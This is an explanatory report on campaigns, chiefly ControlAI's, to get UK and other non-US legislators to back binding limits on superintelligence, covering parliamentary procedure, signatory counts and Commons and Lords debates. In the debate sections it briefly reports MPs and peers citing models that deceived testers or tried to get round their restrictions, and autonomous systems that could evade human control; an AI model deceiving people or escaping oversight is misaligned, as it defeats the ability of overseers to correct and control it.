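# Parliamentarians outside the United States who have endorsed binding limits on superintelligence

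## What a legislator's endorsement is, and what had been promised by 2024

Since December 2024, campaign groups have asked members of parliaments outside the United States to support, publicly and by name, legal limits on the most powerful artificial intelligence. The most active group is ControlAI, a non-profit in London, whose UK statement had 125 signatories by May 2026. Canadian legislators followed in June 2026, and that September an MP from the UK's governing Labour Party introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. People call all of these acts endorsements, though they commit a politician to very different things.

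Superintelligence means AI that would outperform humans across nearly all cognitive work, but campaigners define it in different ways. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, defined it by ability when it collected signatures for a prohibition in October 2025. Its announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses the phrase "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, defines it by danger. In California Insider's *More than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*, Miotti describes AI that can compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upset international stability. Anyone drafting a law has to choose between these definitions. A test of ability could cover a system that would never hurt anyone, while a test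 of danger requires a regulator to find out, ideally in advance, whether a system can escape oversight.

### Four demands that people run together

Binding regulation is the least restrictive of the demands. It means rules with legal force and penalties, unlike companies' voluntary promises. For example, a law could fine developers for hiding safety test results without limiting what they build.

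Under a licensing or testing regime, a company must get permission or pass specified tests before it trains or releases a system. Drug manufacturers in most countries likewise have to satisfy a regulator before they sell a drug. Such a regime is also binding regulation, but it puts the burden of proof on the developer. If no developer could pass the tests, the regime would amount to a ban until one could.

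A moratorium stops work for a set period or until some condition holds. The best-known request for one came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter. A ban legally prohibits developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, and it has no end date unless lawmakers write one in.

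Some texts don't fit neatly into one category. Signatories of the October 2025 statement called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Because the prohibition could be lifted once those conditions were met, it is structured like a moratorium, though it is worded as a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures, which is closer to licensing.

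The distinction matters most in reading ControlAI's list of supporters. Legislators who sign its *Campaign Statement* ask the UK government for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, but the statement does not call for a ban. ControlAI itself goes further and urges the public to press their MPs for legislation prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI. A signature is therefore evidence that a legislator supports regulation, but it does not show whether they would vote for a ban.

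### How a UK legislator can show support

The UK Parliament has two chambers: the House of Commons, with 650 elected MPs, and the House of Lords, whose members, known as peers, are not elected by the public. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also have their own devolved legislatures, whose members can sign a campaign statement but have no vote in the UK Parliament. MPs and peers have the following options, listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

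| Form of support | What it costs the legislator | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a campaign statement | An email, and some embarrassment if the cause turns unpopular | None |
| Signing an early day motion (MPs only) | A signature on the parliamentary record | None |
| Signing a letter to the prime minister | A signature and, on the government side, possible friction with the party leader | None |
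| Making a speech | Preparation, and a public argument to defend | None |
| Tabling an amendment | Drafting, finding allies, facing a minister's reply | Becomes law if both chambers accept it and the bill passes |
| Introducing a private member's bill | A scarce slot and often months of work | Becomes law if it passes every stage |
| Voting against the party whip | Promotion, and possibly a place in the party | Counts as one vote |

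The ranking is rough because the acts that carry the most political risk don't always have the most legal effect. Voting against the party can end a member's career without changing the outcome, while an amendment that a minister likes can become law at almost no risk to the member who proposed it.

Signing a statement happens outside Parliament. ControlAI invites MPs and peers willing to have their name and face on its website to send a short email. Signatories do not promise to vote a particular way, and they can ask to have their names removed. The convention of collective responsibility usually binds frontbenchers to a common position, according to *Whips*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. This makes serving ministers harder to recruit and leaves campaigners mostly with backbenchers, who hold no government or opposition front-bench post.

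An early day motion is a motion that MPs submit for debate in the Commons without a fixed date. Almost none are debated. MPs submitted eight on one day in April 2022 and debated none of them, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *What is an Early Day Motion?* (2022). Other MPs can add their signatures, but the motion has no other effect. The political scientist Philip Cowley searched the database of motions for *The Professor Will See You Now*, his column in the parliamentary magazine The House. He found that 452 motions got more than 200 signatures between 1989 and 2019, about 15 a year. He found none since 2019 and could not say why. The record is 503 signatures, for a motion in the 2001–02 session urging India and Pakistan to settle their differences peacefully.

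Those figures help in judging the size of any list of parliamentary names. Cowley also warns that MPs sign motions for many reasons, often trivial ones, so a single motion may mean little even where patterns across thousands of them are meaningful. The same caution seems right for campaign statements, which are easier to sign and do not appear in Parliament's records.

Letters involve even less procedure. Nobody in Parliament has to register, publish or debate them, and the prime minister doesn't have to reply. MPs treat letters and motions as near substitutes. The Conservative MP Julian Lewis once teased a colleague in the Commons who objected to early day motions on principle, yet had collected the signatures of more than 100 MPs for a letter to the press. But a government backbencher who signs a letter to the prime minister is complaining, however politely, to the person who appoints ministers.

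A speech demands more of a member than a signature because the member has to give reasons, which stay in the official record for opponents to quote. An amendment, which is a proposed change to the text of a bill already before Parliament, goes further. Amendments appeal to backbenchers because the bill usually has government time behind it. The amendment has to fall within the bill's subject, so a campaigner may have to wait for a suitable bill. Members often withdraw an amendment once a minister has replied to it, because they wanted the reply or the publicity and didn't much expect to change the bill.

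Support begins to carry personal risk for a legislator when it means voting against the whip. The whip is a party's written instruction to its members on how to vote, and the colleagues who enforce it are also called whips. Party managers underline the most important votes three times. An MP who defies a three-line whip can lose the chance of promotion or lose the whip, which in practice means expulsion from the parliamentary party. The UK Parliament website explains that the member keeps the seat and sits as an independent. Labour withdrew the whip from seven MPs in July 2024 for voting against the government over the two-child benefit cap. It suspended four more in July 2025 after a rebellion on welfare reform and readmitted them that November.

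The Institute for Government adds that discipline is looser in the Lords, and a peer has no constituency party to placate. So a peer who signs a statement or backs an amendment against the government's wishes risks less than a Labour MP who does the same. A total that counts each as one parliamentarian doesn't show this difference in risk.

### Why most private members' bills fail

A private member's bill is a bill from a legislator who is not a minister. An MP can introduce one in three ways. At the start of each session, a lottery called the ballot gives 20 MPs priority for a bill of their choice. The Ten Minute Rule lets an MP ask the Commons, in a short speech, for leave to introduce a bill. Any MP can also present a bill on a Friday without a speech. Peers can introduce bills in the Lords, but an MP must then adopt them in the Commons, where other business usually comes first.

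The Ten Minute Rule attracts campaigners because its slot comes after Question Time on Tuesdays and Wednesdays, when the chamber and the press gallery are likely to be busy. Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019) describes the procedure. Party whips share out the slots, one a day, in proportion to party size. The MP speaks for up to ten minutes without interruption, and one opponent may reply at similar length. The bill is then introduced without a vote unless somebody objects, in which case the Commons votes on whether to allow it in. The MP then names a Friday for second reading, the stage at which a chamber first debates and votes on the principle of a bill. At this point the bill may be little more than a title. An MP who wanted only the speech need not have the text printed, but the bill can go no further without a printed text.

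Winning leave to introduce a bill is a much smaller achievement than winning a vote on its principle. Many MPs let a colleague introduce a bill because stopping it would take effort and the bill is very unlikely to progress.

Private members' bills fail mainly for lack of time. The Commons sets aside 13 Fridays a session for them, at five hours each, for a total of 65 hours. Ballot bills have priority on the first seven Fridays, and from the eighth onwards the bills that have progressed furthest go first. Only the first bill on a Friday's list is certain of a debate. The Speaker does not limit the length of speeches, so one or two determined opponents can keep talking until 2.30pm, when the debate stops and the bill goes back in the queue. Supporters can end the speeches with a closure motion, but at least 100 MPs must vote for it, on a day when most members are in their constituencies.

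After 2.30pm the Clerk reads out the titles of the bills the House has not reached. Each can still pass second reading without debate, unless a single MP calls out "Object". On 4 July 2025, objections stopped 44 bills in a row, including bills on ticket sales, pet microchips, horticultural peat and the sovereignty of the British Indian Ocean Territory (Hansard transcript, Parallel Parliament, 2025). The objection often comes from the government's own side.

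Ministers can also hold up a bill less openly. A bill that involves new public spending needs a money resolution before a committee can consider its clauses, and only the government can propose one. Only one committee at a time examines private members' bills unless ministers agree to a second.

MPs and peers introduced more than 2,500 of these bills between 2010 and 2024, and 110 became law, according to the Institute for Government's *Private members' bills*. Only about a quarter had a second reading debate scheduled. Ballot bills were far more likely to pass than Ten Minute Rule bills. The session-by-session figures in the Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills (PMBs)* add up to 83 laws from 220 ballot bills over those years, against 5 from 806 Ten Minute Rule bills. All five date from the 2017–19 session or earlier. Bills that started in the Lords did little better than Ten Minute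 Rule bills, with 5 laws from 523.

There are exceptions, and campaigners like to cite them. In 1967, Parliament legalised abortion in Great Britain and decriminalised homosexuality in England and Wales through private members' bills. After the Conservative MP Christopher Chope blocked a bill against upskirting in June 2018, the government introduced its own version. A failed bill can therefore do some good by embarrassing ministers into acting, but this works only if they agree with the aim or at least find it awkward to oppose.

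### From the extinction statement to an unkept promise, 2023–2024

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's Conservative prime minister, responded that the government was looking at the matter very carefully.

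Very few sitting legislators signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories include Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, and two British peers, Lord Fairfax of Cameron and Lord Strathcarron, who both later signed ControlAI's statement as well. Martin Rees, the astronomer, also sits in the Lords but signed as a Cambridge professor. The organisers mainly sought signatures from scientists and other experts, so the small number of politicians is weak evidence of what politicians thought. The one-sentence statement also proposed no policy, so a legislator could sign it and favour any of the four demands, or none.

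Sunak's government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Several leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release, and Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to do the testing. None of this had legal force, and a company that broke its word would have faced no penalty under the agreement. The Conservatives' approach relied on "voluntary measures on developers", a government phrase quoted in Lewis Silkin's *Navigating the UK's digital regulation landscape*.

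Three weeks later, on 22 November 2023, the Conservative backbencher Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in the House of Lords. It would have created an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators, required businesses that use AI to appoint a responsible officer, and required those training AI to account for the data and intellectual property they had used. The bill would have imposed binding rules on AI in general, but it had no special regime for the most powerful models and did not mention superintelligence.

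The Lords passed it in May 2024. That is weaker evidence of support than it sounds, because peers generally do not talk out private members' bills and the procedure is simpler than in the Commons. The bill reached the Commons just before Parliament closed for the general election, and it lapsed. Holmes reintroduced it on 4 March 2025. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025) lists only that first reading, which is a formality, for the 2024–26 session.

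In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, said that a Labour government would replace the voluntary arrangement with a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their test data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. In its election manifesto of 13 June 2024, the party made a broader commitment to "ensure the safe development and use of AI models" through "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

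That pledge appears in the chapter on growth, the Labour Party's *Kickstart economic growth*, shortly after promises to support the AI sector and remove planning barriers to new data centres. In the same sentence as the pledge, the party promises to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. So it was willing to promise a ban where it wanted one, and for powerful AI models it promised regulation. It did not say which companies it meant, what the rules would require or when it would introduce a bill.

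A manifesto promise has no legal force, but it affects what Parliament does. By convention, the Lords do not vote down a government bill at second reading if it carries out a manifesto promise. Hilary Armstrong, a former Labour chief whip, told the Institute for Government that part of the job was to go to the prime minister with a list of manifesto items not yet touched. Labour's pledge on AI also made it less risky for its backbenchers to press for binding regulation, since they were asking ministers only for what the party had already offered voters.

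Labour won the election on 4 July 2024 with a very large majority. The newsletter Transformer expected Kyle to take over the technology department, put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing and make the leading laboratories release their safety data. Kyle got the job. In the King's Speech on 17 July, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for the session, ministers said they would seek to establish appropriate legislation placing requirements on developers of the most powerful models. They gave no detail in the speech or the briefing notes, as Bird & Bird observed, and listed no AI bill for the session.

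By the end of 2024 the government had not published a bill, even in draft. Two years after the manifesto, as Andy Burnham was taking over as prime minister, Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* was still urging Labour to deliver what it had promised.

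## How ControlAI recruited UK signatories, December 2024 to December 2025

ControlAI based its UK campaign on Labour's unkept manifesto pledge. From late 2024, its staff asked parliamentarians of any party to remind ministers of the pledge. In December 2025, they announced that more than 100 had agreed.

### The organisation and its plan

Before founding ControlAI, Andrea Miotti headed strategy and governance at Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, according to a draft Wikipedia entry. ControlAI's *About Us* lists the group as a private company limited by guarantee in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States. Both are non-profit forms, and American tax law lets a 501(c)(4) lobby much more freely than a charity. Before turning to superintelligence, the group worked on the Bletchley summit, the EU's draft AI Act and measures against deepfakes, according to its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments*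 (2025).

ControlAI's entry in the German parliament's lobby register, filed from an address in Washington, lists one large donor, Secure Future Research (Bundestag, 2026). It gave between €110,001 and €120,000 for general purposes between February and December 2025. That would not pay the nine to fifteen full-time staff ControlAI had over the period, so most of its money presumably comes from elsewhere. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* describes the budget as small compared with the scale of the problem (Miotti, 2026).

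The recruitment drive is part of a larger strategy, the Direct Institutional Plan, which ControlAI dates from March 2025. The plan has two steps, which ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* sets out. Campaigners first draft policies aimed at superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. They then inform everybody with a part in the democratic process, from legislators to journalists, and ask each of them to take a position. The policies include:

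- a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence
- prohibitions on precursors such as automated AI research and hacking
- a duty on companies to show, before they run a system, that it will not use forbidden capabilities
- licences for advanced AI development

By March 2025 ControlAI had been recruiting UK legislators for some months, and it called that work a pilot for the plan.

*Designing the DIP* explains why ControlAI went to legislators. The group objects to organisations that test AI systems for dangerous behaviour but leave others to act on the results, and to funders who try to place trusted people inside companies and governments. It prefers to state its aims openly and persuade elected officials. It defines success as national bans on superintelligence backed by an international agreement, which any legislator could have learned by looking the group up.

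### From cold email to public supporter

In May 2026 two members of Torchbearer Community, one of whom signs as lgonza, published an assessment of the campaign. Their group collaborates with ControlAI. The assessment lists five steps: cold outreach, briefing, sign-up, public statement and parliamentary action. Most of what is known about how the steps worked comes from Leticia García Martínez, ControlAI's senior policy adviser for the UK, who led the meetings.

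ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), García Martínez recalls first looking for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI. This was slow, and cold emails worked better than expected. When members didn't reply, García Martínez kept following up, on the theory that busy people answer whatever is at the top of their inbox. Some members said thank you for the reminders. At the end of meetings, García Martínez tried to ask which colleagues might also be interested, and requested introductions to any who were hard to reach.

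Two ControlAI staff usually gave each briefing, which took about 45 minutes. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots. MPs had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituency work, and some peers had none. Legislators with so little staff and knowledge of AI have few ways to check what visitors tell them about it. Several said that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits.

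The advisers began by showing parliamentarians the 2023 extinction statement and the names of the scientists and company heads who had signed it, rather than by asserting that AI might kill everyone. Then they explained that engineers train an AI system on data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and so cannot fully explain what it does. They compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must demonstrate safety first. Strictly, that comparison is an argument for licensing, which is more than the campaign statement requests. The advisers also brought press cuttings and a YouGov poll, run with ControlAI, in which 87% supported making developers prove their systems safe before release.

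Some parliamentarians suspected technology executives of exaggerating the danger to attract investment. The advisers replied that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak about the risks and that some company employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to do so. A staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any project that posed unacceptable risks.

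ControlAI then asked parliamentarians to sign a text containing the word "extinction", although staffers and MPs who saw an early version had warned that nobody would sign it with that word included. By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and one in three had signed. García Martínez considers a signature the best test of whether a briefing was worthwhile, because parliamentarians are usually too polite to call one a waste of time.

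ControlAI then published the names, which helped it recruit more. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the first supporters as the hardest to find, because no one else had signed yet and taking a stance seemed riskier. The list grew from about 10 names to 40 or 50 in step with the number of briefings. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. Far fewer went on to speak publicly. The paper credits the briefings with 20 public statements about extinction risk, so at most about one signatory in six had made one by May 2026.

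The last step is action in Parliament. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to object: "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." After that, García Martínez tried to bring up practical next steps earlier. ControlAI invites members to introduce its full draft bill, which was written with help from parliamentary lawyers and has been presented to the prime minister's office. Its staff also advise on debates and amendments. García Martínez says talks with parliamentarians turned towards prohibition as they came to understand the issue better, which means that many signatories heard the case for a ban after they had signed.

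### What the signatories agreed to

The campaign statement has four sentences in three paragraphs. In the first paragraph, signatories state that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A legislator could accept this claim about what others have said and remain unsure about the risk, though one who thought the idea absurd would be unlikely to sign. ControlAI tends to describe the commitment more strongly. When Lord Goldsmith signed in November 2025, ControlAI (2025) announced that he was "acknowledging the extinction threat posed by AI".

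In the middle paragraph, signatories first praise specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, for its benefits to growth and public services. They then make the boldest claim in the text, that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The claim uses "would" rather than "could" or "might", and the text does not define superintelligence. Anyone who believes this has good reason to oppose building such systems at all, but the signatories do not draw that conclusion.

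They end by asking the UK to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which is Labour's manifesto pledge in slightly different words. They do not specify which systems count, who would regulate them, what the penalties would be or when to legislate. They also do not ask for a ban, a moratorium or licences. Ministers could satisfy them with a fairly modest law. The vagueness probably helped ControlAI to recruit across parties.

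ControlAI's statement for the public, *Sign our open statement*, is stronger than the one UK lawmakers supported. It calls on governments to introduce binding rules immediately "to prevent the development of dangerous AI models". That is much closer to a ban, although the word "dangerous" leaves its scope open. On the same page, ControlAI claims more than 200,000 supporters and mentions that over 100 UK lawmakers "have supported our statement about AI Risk". A hurried reader could easily assume that the lawmakers had signed the public statement.

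### How fast the list grew

Sources differ on when the campaign began. García Martínez dates the first briefings and requests to September 2024 and the start of systematic briefing to November, while Miotti and lgonza both count from December. Using the December date, lgonza and the co-author calculate a rate of about 94 signatories a year up to May 2026. Counting from September 2024 would reduce it to about 75.

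| Date | Signatories | Approximate monthly gain since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | More than 20 | 7 (from December 2024) |
| 3 November 2025 | More than 85 | 8 |
| 8 December 2025 | More than 100 | 13 |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | 5 |

The monthly gains are approximate, because ControlAI announced most of the totals as "more than" a round number. They still support García Martínez's account of faster growth once the list had 40 or 50 names, at least for the autumn of 2025. In early November ControlAI was announcing new supporters every few days, including Lord Robathan on the 7th and Lord Goldsmith, the 90th, on the 11th. But the list grew more slowly in the five months after the December announcement than at any earlier stage, and at the end of July 2026 *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the total at more than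 125. Growth may have slowed because ControlAI's few advisers were by then spending more time on debates and amendments, or because they had already reached the people who were easiest to persuade.

Booth (2025), in *Scores of parliamentarians push for curbs on most powerful AI*, reported in the Guardian on 8 December that the list had passed 100. He wrote that members of both Houses and the devolved legislatures wanted binding regulation, and described growing concern that ministers were moving too slowly in the face of industry lobbying. The supporters included Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, and Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary. A day later Hersey (2025), in *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation*, written for the regulatory news service MLex, described the campaign as a call on the government to keep its commitment to legislate.

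ControlAI called the group the world's first coalition of lawmakers to recognise the threat from AI. lgonza and a co-author looked for an earlier one in the United States, the EU, the UK and Canada and found none, but they say their search was not exhaustive.

The same assessment partly supports the complaint about lobbying. Using government transparency records from late 2024 to late 2025, it counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, it counted 314 meetings with the industry and its allies and none with ControlAI. The assessment cautions that these figures are not directly comparable, because ControlAI concentrates on backbench MPs and peers while companies go to ministers, who are supposed to meet the industries they oversee. Even so,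 a campaign can win over many backbenchers without reaching the people who decide whether to publish a bill.

### How many signatures came from briefings

lgonza and their co-author report that by 5 May 2026, about three staff working on the UK Parliament had held at least 160 meetings and ControlAI had 125 signatories. By their count, 48.5% of the parliamentarians who had a meeting and did not already support the campaign signed afterwards. This rate excludes people who signed by email without a meeting, or in person before the meeting began.

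Briefings cannot account for the whole list. Even if all 160 meetings had been first briefings with people who had not yet signed, a 48.5% success rate would have produced about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so must have come some other way.

The true gap is probably wider, because some meetings were follow-ups or involved only staff. García Martínez counts 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026, 126 of them with parliamentarians in person. At a rate of 48.5%, those 126 briefings would have produced about 61 signatures, but ControlAI already had around 110.

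Emails from constituents explain only a few of the rest. ControlAI's UK subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza and the co-author credit with 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. García Martínez says the emails had a larger indirect effect, because they made MPs notice the issue before a colleague or an adviser raised it.

Many of the remaining 40 or so signatories most likely followed colleagues, though others may have needed no persuading. García Martínez mentions that existing supporters made introductions, and that some people with no earlier contact with ControlAI became involved after hearing others speak. A parliamentarian who signs on a friend's recommendation may have thought about the subject less than one who sat through a briefing.

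The share of briefed parliamentarians who signed rose from one in three in May 2025 to nearly one in two a year later. If the two figures are comparable, about two-thirds of those briefed after May 2025 must have signed. The advisers had practised their pitch by then and could show a list of respectable names. They were also meeting more parliamentarians sent by supporters, and these were presumably more sympathetic to begin with.

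The 48.5% rate covers only lawmakers who were willing to spend 45 minutes hearing about extinction risk, so it also isn't an estimate of opinion across Parliament. ControlAI wrote to all UK lawmakers, according to Miotti, but most of them never had a meeting.

All these figures come from ControlAI or from people who work with it. lgonza and the co-author took their data from ControlAI's impact report, website and staff. Their assessment concludes that ControlAI deserves more funding. Some ControlAI employees founded Torchbearer Community, and ControlAI commented on a draft of the assessment. lgonza and the co-author disclose all of this and call it an obvious potential conflict of interest. The number of signatories is the most trustworthy figure, because the names are public and any legislator listed by mistake could object. Outsiders can't check the conversion rate or the number of signatures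 credited to emails in the same way.

### PauseAI's letter to Google DeepMind

Besides ControlAI, the activist group PauseAI UK also collected parliamentarians' signatures in 2025. On 29 August it published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, signed by 60 UK parliamentarians. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that they accused the company of violating its safety commitments when it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. According to TIME, Google released the model in March without details of its safety testing, which the signatories called "a dangerous precedent".

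The commitments were the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that Google and other developers made in 2024. According to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025), the signatories wanted the company to clarify its commitments on deployment and on working with government testers, and to publish a timeline for its safety evaluations.

PauseAI also recruited differently. Its members emailed their own MPs and asked them to sign, as *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* explains. This seems to have worked far better than constituents' emails did for ControlAI, perhaps because PauseAI was asking for less. Signing meant criticising one company over one lapse, which is more comfortable for a Labour backbencher than telling ministers they have not kept a promise.

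The letter's signatories asked a company to honour a voluntary pledge, whereas ControlAI's signatories ask the government for a law. Some parliamentarians may have signed the letter because they think voluntary pledges are enough if companies keep them, while others may have taken the episode as proof that only legal duties will work. Baroness Kidron and Lord Browne signed both texts, so adding the letter's 60 names to ControlAI's total would count them twice. It would also count some people as supporters of binding regulation when they had only asked a company to keep its pledge.

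## Westminster debates and the emergency shutdown amendment, December 2025 to summer 2026

Two days after the Guardian reported that ControlAI had more than 100 supporters, MPs spent 90 minutes debating AI safety. Peers then raised superintelligence four times in under four weeks, and in March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment meant to let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency. The legislators who spoke had to be far more specific about what they wanted than ControlAI's statement required, and they wanted quite different things.

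### The Commons debate of 10 December 2025

The debate took place in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs cannot vote on the topic. Campaigners followed it closely. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, opened by thanking two people from PauseAI for their help, and a Labour MP noted that ControlAI's staff were in the public gallery (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

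Mohamed argued that if Parliament waits for stronger AI systems before it regulates, it may be too late to regain control. AI companies openly aim to build systems that exceed human ability in every field, and they want to use AI to speed up that work. Mohamed listed tests in which existing models had deceived people or tried to get round their restrictions. Mohamed asked for an AI bill with cross-party support, and perhaps a select committee on AI, but not for a ban.

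Twelve backbenchers followed, with about three minutes each. Most talked about other issues, such as chatbots that give medical advice, deepfakes, scams, copyright and bias against women. Only Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, called for a limit on building superintelligence. He wanted a worldwide ban until people can understand and control it, and accepted that the ban would work only if the United States and China took part. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, asked for compulsory advance evaluations of the most powerful models, which is closer to a testing regime than a limit. Shockat Adam, another independent, wanted a stronger legal remit for the AI Security Institute (the government's testing body, formerly the AI Safety Institute) but said the question was not whether to halt AI.

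Some speakers doubted that Parliament could regulate the technology at all. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, compared doing so to regulating the wheel instead of the car, and wanted the law to deal with how people use AI. Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives, complained that ministers kept putting off the binding regulation in Labour's manifesto, but also called it "naive at best and dangerous at worst" to expect hostile states to obey international protocols on AI development.

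Kanishka Narayan, the minister who replied, said that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use". On this view, regulators should examine an AI system when, for example, a bank or hospital uses it, under existing laws on data protection, equality, competition and online safety. Narayan would not speculate about future legislation. Responding to Lake and others on international action, the minister said that Britain was working with allies on security standards, but did not mention a prohibition. MPs then agreed without a vote to a standard, non-binding motion that the House "has considered AI safety".

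### Peers turn to superintelligence

The Lords addressed the subject more directly on 8 January 2026, when Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative who had signed ControlAI's statement, secured a short debate on keeping advanced AI controllable. Fairfax called superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), and based his question on a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that may evade human control.

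On 26 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had to regulate the development of superintelligent AI. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, answered that people still disagreed about what superintelligence meant and whether anyone could achieve it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, pointed out that 18 months after promising binding regulation, Labour had not even published a consultation. Two known signatories also spoke in the exchange, which Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces. Lord Browne of Ladyton suggested that a lack of rules can hold innovation back, and asked whether existing regulators were adequate. Viscount Camrose argued that any regulation of superintelligence has to be global because companies can develop AI almost anywhere. Both had asked for binding regulation in the UK when they signed, but if Camrose is right, a British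 law would probably not achieve much by itself.

Three days later Hunt led a debate on whether the government would propose an international moratorium. Ten peers spoke before the minister, and the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026) shows them evenly split.

| Position on an international moratorium | Peers |
|---|---|
| In favour, or in favour of a prohibition | Hunt (Labour), Strasburger and Clement-Jones (Liberal Democrat), Foster (non-affiliated), the Bishop of Hereford |
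| Desirable, but not possible in the short term | Neville-Jones (Conservative) |
| Unenforceable or unworkable | Tarassenko and Patel (crossbenchers, who belong to no party) |
| Against a one-sided moratorium | Markham (Conservative) |
| Against suppressing development | Stevenson (Labour) |

Hunt and Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee both thanked ControlAI for its support, which shows that the group was helping speakers but not that either had signed its statement. Clement-Jones came closest to speaking for the signatories as a whole. He told peers that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's UK campaign, and in the next sentence listed a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence among the campaign's proposals. Listeners would have concluded that those parliamentarians supported a ban, but the statement they had signed asks only for binding regulation.

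Hunt argued for a moratorium on the grounds that each company races because its competitors do, so none can safely slow down alone. Hunt quoted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said in Davos the week before that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. Governments face a similar problem with military AI, but Hunt thought they had something to agree on because no country, including the United States and China, had an interest in losing control of its own weapons or infrastructure. Hunt was asking for a conditional halt rather than a permanent ban, so that development would proceed only in a safe and controllable way.

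Lord Strasburger said that expert estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe ran from 5% to 20%, when even 1% would be unthinkable in aviation. The Bishop of Hereford argued that good decisions need wisdom and love as well as intelligence, so the world should wait until developers can build those virtues into machines and shut the machines down safely. Taken literally, that condition might never be met, which would make the bishop's moratorium a ban in practice.

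### Embryo research and arms treaties as precedents

During the questions on 26 January, the Conservative peer Baroness Harding of Winscombe asked for a commission on superintelligence similar to the Warnock inquiry. The government had asked the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982 to lead an inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology. Her committee proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days. Hunt later told peers that scientists could then keep an embryo alive for only two days, so the committee had settled the moral question before the technology arrived. Harding worried that the AI Security Institute was working out only what AI does, not what it should do. Lloyd replied that the institute already worked with other research bodies, and did not take up the idea of a commission.

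Hunt repeated the comparison three days later. He added that Warnock's rules had reassured the public and so given British embryo research a competitive advantage, an argument likely to appeal to a government preoccupied with growth. Lord Tarassenko also supported a commission, but instead of a moratorium. Clement-Jones recalled that a Lords committee on AI had recommended the Warnock approach eight years earlier and that nobody had followed it.

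The comparison shows that a country can set a limit early without driving research away, but it is less helpful on what the limit should be. The 14-day rule allows research up to a point that a laboratory can easily measure, and none of the peers suggested anything as measurable for superintelligence. A similar process could also be too slow. Parliament did not write the 14-day limit into law until 1990, eight years after Warnock began, and Clement-Jones told the House that many experts expect superintelligence within five to ten years.

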